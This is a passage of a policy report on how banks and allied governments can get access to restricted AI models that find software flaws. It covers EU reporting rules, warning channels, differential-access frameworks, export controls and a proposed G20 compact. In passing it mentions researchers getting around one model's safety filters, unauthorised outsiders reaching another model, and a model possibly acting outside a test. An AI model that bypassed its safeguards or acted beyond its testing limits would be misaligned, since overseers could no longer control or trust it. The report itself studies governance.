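The first two deadlines are the same for a severe incident, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer sends each report to ENISA and a national response team through a single platform that ENISA operates. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it.

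The Act gives Europe a legal right to certain findings, a right it could not obtain by asking for Mythos. An American company that learns attackers are exploiting its database software must inform European authorities within 24 hours, regardless of US-EU relations. A bank that uses the database can then restrict access to it before a patch is ready.

The reporting duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that someone is exploiting a flaw. If an American bank uses Mythos to find a flaw in a European payment product and tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer has to deal with it but doesn't have to report it to ENISA unless attackers are using it. The Act also doesn't cover software that a bank writes purely for its own use. The cryptographic weaknesses appear to fall outside the reporting duty too, since neither the companies nor the agencies have reported an attack that used them.

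In 2023 more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that such reports would give dozens of government agencies details of unpatched flaws, which would create a tempting target for hackers and might help intelligence services. The final law lets a national response team delay passing on a report for good security reasons, and in exceptional cases lets a manufacturer limit what ENISA sees at first. These exceptions make a leak less likely, but a bank's own national agency may learn of a flaw late as a result.

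### What gets through to a bank

None of these channels lets a bank use a model. They differ in whether their messages contain enough detail for a bank to act on.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it carries | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Agencies of five countries | Classified findings, public warnings | Hours or days once an agency decides to share |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Financial authorities of the G7 and the EU | Crisis coordination, general guidance | Hours or days in a crisis, otherwise months |
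| Financial Stability Board | Authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, plus EU institutions | Common rules and formats | Months or years |
| EU incident framework | EU and national financial authorities | Incident information | First notices from banks within 24 hours |
| FS-ISAC | About 5,000 financial firms | Warnings, signs of attack, some findings | Minutes or hours if a member shares |
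| CVE and the EU database | Open to all | Published findings | Usually when the flaw becomes public |
| Cyber Resilience Act reports | Manufacturers, national response teams, ENISA | Findings about exploited flaws | First report within 24 hours |

Warning systems serve banks best when attackers are already using a flaw in a common product. A victim can warn other banks through FS-ISAC, the manufacturer has to report the flaw to European authorities and tell its customers, and a CVE number lets everyone match the warning to the patch. A bank in Lisbon may then know enough to protect itself about as soon as one in New York.

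Banks are much less likely to hear about a flaw that endangers them if a restricted model found it and nobody has exploited it. The finder tells the manufacturer, and a bank that uses the product has no general right to be told before the patch. This is reasonable for most products because of the risk of leaks, but it is harder to defend for a payment system that a few dozen banks share and cannot easily replace. The supplier could warn those banks under a confidentiality agreement and suggest a temporary protection, but none of the channels above requires it to.

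Warnings about flaws in a bank's own code can pass through these channels only if someone has searched the code. The NCSC received a briefing on the cryptographic weaknesses because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, but that membership did not help find errors in British banks' old payment programs.

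## Proposals for deciding who gets access

Cyber agencies and banks can warn others about a flaw only after someone has found it. In 2026 a few American companies, and at times the US government, decided who could use the best models to look for flaws. Researchers and other governments have proposed clearer rules for that decision, different people to make it, and ways for banks to benefit without using a restricted model themselves.

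### Matching the model to the defender

"Differential access" means controlling who can use an AI model's hacking abilities so that defenders get more out of them than attackers do. Policy researchers worked out the idea in detail in 2025, before Project Glasswing existed. Under their framework, AI developers choose among three approaches according to how dangerous a model is.

| Approach | Kind of model | Who can use it |
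|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage Access | Medium risk, and some high | Vetted users, in tiers |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as one that gives a small gang the skills of a state | A few closely supervised defenders, while others may receive only its findings |

The developer measures the model's skill in several areas on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score as the overall rating. For example, a model that scores 2 at writing malicious software and 5 at finding flaws is rated 5.

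It then rates possible users on how safely and quickly they could use the model and how much harm would follow if attackers broke into their systems. At a minimum, every user must have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how staff use the model, and a record of dealing with incidents.

The framework would give priority to "keystone defenders", such as the makers of operating systems, and to critical organisations with too few specialists of their own, such as many power companies. It would help the power companies largely through their suppliers. Independent security researchers would come next, and would probably be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became much more dangerous.

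Glasswing closely resembles one of the framework's sample schemes, in which a small group of keystone defenders fixes important software before attackers get a similar model. The framework also counts national cyber agencies, such as CISA and Britain's NCSC, as keystone defenders, but CISA waited about nine weeks for access.

The framework does not rank banks, but its criteria would suit large ones because they include strict regulation, experienced security staff and importance across borders. A large bank in London or Paris would probably score about as well as JPMorganChase, because location counts against an organisation mainly if the organisation has ties to hostile countries. The access gap between allied banks therefore did not result from differential access as such. However, the framework leaves the assignment of real organisations to tiers for later research, so a developer could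 follow it in good faith and still start with the companies it already knew.

Monitoring is the condition most likely to cause trouble. To spot misuse, a developer may want to see what users ask and what the model answers, but those exchanges can reveal weaknesses in a defender's systems. ENISA and Anthropic worked on this problem for part of the summer. The framework suggests technical remedies, such as processing sensitive data in a sealed-off part of a computer chip, but these would have to work for very large models.

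*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes similar rules for the most capable models and lists finance among their uses. Users could reach these models only through a hosted service or a formal agreement. Identity checks, logs and revocable access would help trace every use to an accountable party. But logs would point to the wrong person if someone stole access, a weakness shown by the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview on its first day. Banks would also want to know who could revoke their access and on what grounds, which nobody could tell them in June.

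### Should a company choose?

Some critics of Glasswing object mainly to a company making the choices, rather than to the choices Anthropic made. Deciding which countries can strengthen their defences first is a power that normally belongs to governments. Even a principle that sounds reasonable, such as protecting democracies, requires the company to decide which countries qualify. Where two sides both claim to be the government, giving the model to one helps that side win, and staying out may also affect the result. An ally may become more authoritarian after its agencies have received the model, and political scientists struggle to measure such a change while it is happening. A powerful rival may demand the same access, or press a smaller country to share its access.

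A simpler principle, such as serving credible defenders first, runs into the same problem. An American company may think first of infrastructure that Americans use, while people elsewhere may consider their own cyber agency the more credible defender. The critics conclude that a public body should make these decisions, or at least that companies should follow agreed rules and answer to someone outside the company. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, took a similar view in September, saying that governments must take the biggest decisions over AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026).

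The hardest of these cases did not come up publicly in 2026. Anthropic turned down a member of a Chinese think tank and OpenAI offered its tools to Ukraine's government, but neither decision was difficult for an American company. The disputes were about the order in which friendly democracies got access. The critics have a good point about accountability here, because Anthropic named its launch partners but not the other members, and did not publish the reasoning behind its estimates of how many people an attack could affect.

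The case for letting companies decide who gets access rests on speed and the number of applicants. In April, Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organisations, and the White House objected. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best security tools, and that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. An international committee could not vet so many applicants one by one, and might not agree on its rules before such models went on general sale. Companies also compete, so a bank that one turns away can apply to another.

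### Should the home government choose?

A government may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that the June export order was partly a response to fears that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. If that happened, an intelligence agency was better placed than Anthropic's staff to recognise the group. A government can also negotiate with other governments, as the US Treasury did with Japan. Its own voters can remove it, but people affected in other countries, such as bank customers in Madrid, can't.

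The US government handled access poorly in June, cutting off allies without published criteria and letting them back in without explaining how it chose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* puts much of the blame on the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with export controls and supply-chain designations. Such a law might fix that, but the government would still have a conflict of interest. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries, which gives the government a reason to leave some flaws unrepaired, including some in software that allied banks use.

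Customers may also go elsewhere. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai quickly promoted a new open model as free of borders, while Japan's Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". CEPA wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers. Advertisements and commentary are weak evidence that many customers left, and American companies still had the strongest models.

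Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, want governments that host AI developers to publish their criteria for restricting models. They also want developers to keep serving allied cyber agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure when a government restricts access for everyone else. Their paper, *Sovereign by necessity?*, points out that the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own system, Galileo, rather than rely on American goodwill.

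Dividing the work would answer many of the objections to both sides. Governments could publish the rules, companies could process the applications, and a separate body could hear appeals. Anthropic's October application form provides only for the processing, since the company also writes the rules and judges any repeat application.

### Four practical arrangements

Allies could improve access without first settling who should have the final say. The assessments in this table are judgements based on the events of 2026.

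| Arrangement | Main cost | Risk of leaks | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence exemptions for allies | Vetting organisations and keeping the list current | Each approved organisation gives intruders another way in | The US Commerce Department and the developer |
| One body that scans for many | Specialists who can learn unfamiliar systems | Few people use the model, but one place holds many banks' flaws | The developer, the body's government and each bank |
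| Joint testing by national institutes | Skilled testers and secure computers | Few users, but a model may act outside the test | The developer, for unreleased models, and both governments |
| General release with safeguards | Legitimate work that the filters block | Anyone with an account can try to get around the filters | The developer and, in practice, the US government |

**Licence exemptions** would let developers supply certain allied users while an export control is in force. The precedent is strong encryption, which the United States treated as a munition in the 1990s and restricted for export. In 1998 it let companies sell strong encryption to banks in 45 countries without a licence for each bank, once officials had reviewed the product. By 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to industry pressure and to the spread of the knowledge through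 academic papers and open-source software.

The comparison is limited because Mythos runs on Anthropic's computers, and an exemption protects a bank only until officials cancel it. A bank that bought encryption software in 1998 could keep using it whatever Washington did next.

Deciding access by country is also crude. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The 18 did not include Portugal or Austria, which are both in the euro area, so the rule would have split banks under the same European supervisor into two groups. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations applied. Naming the organisations that get access works better. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's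 Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, did this for Mythos 5, and the same wording could cover an allied central bank.

Exemptions would have solved only a small part of the problem in 2026. The big British lenders still didn't have Mythos on 14 July, 98 days after Glasswing began, and the export order had been in force for only 18 of those days. An exemption lets a developer serve a bank but doesn't require it to. Exemptions would be more useful with the advance consultation that Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend, because banks could then finish a search or move to another model before losing access.

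**A trusted scanning body** would run the model and give each bank only the results. The 2025 framework suggests this for models too dangerous to share widely. The body could report flaws or, with a bank's permission, attack the bank's systems as a hostile state might. CISA's work on American government code is a small example. In Europe, ENISA would be a natural candidate because it already has Mythos 5, but its access does not currently cover banks.

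A public body that searched banks' software for vulnerabilities would have limited capacity. If one team needed two weeks (an invented figure) to search a bank's most important programs, ten teams would need 154 days to search those of the 110 banks that received the ECB's letter. The last bank would therefore get its results later than if it had waited the 136 days that banks had to wait for Anthropic's commercial scanning service. A public body would do the most good by starting with payment systems and small banks that can't do the work themselves.

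Banks would also have to trust the service with their code. If a supervisor ran it, they might fear penalties for whatever it found. If an intelligence agency ran it, they might fear that the agency would keep some flaws secret for its own use. The framework warns of both problems. A body owned jointly by the banks would avoid them, but it would still need very good security and the developer's permission to scan code for others.

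**Joint testing** has already happened. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart published a shared assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot had announced a week earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It could not use any of them to run arbitrary code, whereas the best closed models did so with about 20.

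Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so defenders everywhere had a few days' notice of roughly what attackers would soon be able to download. Such notice helps a bank decide how urgently to act, even if it has no access to a restricted model.

Testing unreleased models together is harder, because developers can still choose which institutes to invite. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of testing before it released Mythos 5.1, although American testers had the model. An agreement letting either institute share models with the other would solve this problem, if developers accepted it. It might also have helped in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Amazon researchers' finding was and had no joint assessment to consult. But AISI's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that testing would not give a country's banks earlier access.

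**General release** reaches the most defenders, but it is risky. Soon after Fable 5's release, the Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, and the stronger filter that followed interrupted harmless work more often.

Even so, general release is the only one of the four arrangements that gives a medium-sized bank in an allied country a strong model without requiring an application or diplomatic help. Its main drawback for banks is that the filters are strictest for the kind of work security teams do. It therefore works best with a quick way for verified defenders to get looser filters, which both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer.

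### A reserve that allies control

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that allies can rely on any promise of access. They advise governments to have organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, and to keep an open-weight model ready on computers in their own country. They estimate that a national facility for running such models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a frontier model would.

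Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small bank that had the weights would still need a shared facility. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which could leave both an ally's main supplier and its substitute subject to US decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights locally and regularly practising the switch.

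In a June memorandum, the US president similarly told the country's own national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham presented the plan to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

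- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four includes a promise to give defenders access to a model. Burnham came closest when he explained the last one to the MPs. He said developers should focus on how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This is the basic idea of differential access, but he did not say who the good actors were or who would choose them. Anthropic could reasonably claim that Glasswing already fit that description in April, when no British bank was known to be a member.

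Other parts of the plan could help indirectly. Burnham suggested the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. If several governments trusted the same experts, they would have less reason to delay a release or cut off foreign users over a disputed finding. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Narayan (2026) had already promised an initial view of the areas where Britain wanted progress in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

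Agreement will be difficult. In September all the G20 members backed an American framework that favors existing regulators over new ones, although TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) noted that they still differed widely on oversight and safety. The supporters included China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Their membership helps with an agreement on keeping AI under human control, which needs the government of every major developer. But it makes the G20 a poor place to negotiate access for defenders, because the United States is unlikely to promise all 20 members early use of its best hacking models.

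A smaller group would suit that purpose better. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that like-minded countries agree to maintain access, make emergency exceptions for defenders, and restrain their use of models as leverage. The G7's finance ministers have at least discussed the subject, and Britain could pursue such an agreement alongside the Compact.

It would have to move faster than the G20. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, almost 20 months after Glasswing began. If open-weight models keep following closed ones as closely as AISI found in July, attackers will have had a free equivalent of Mythos Preview for at least a year by then.
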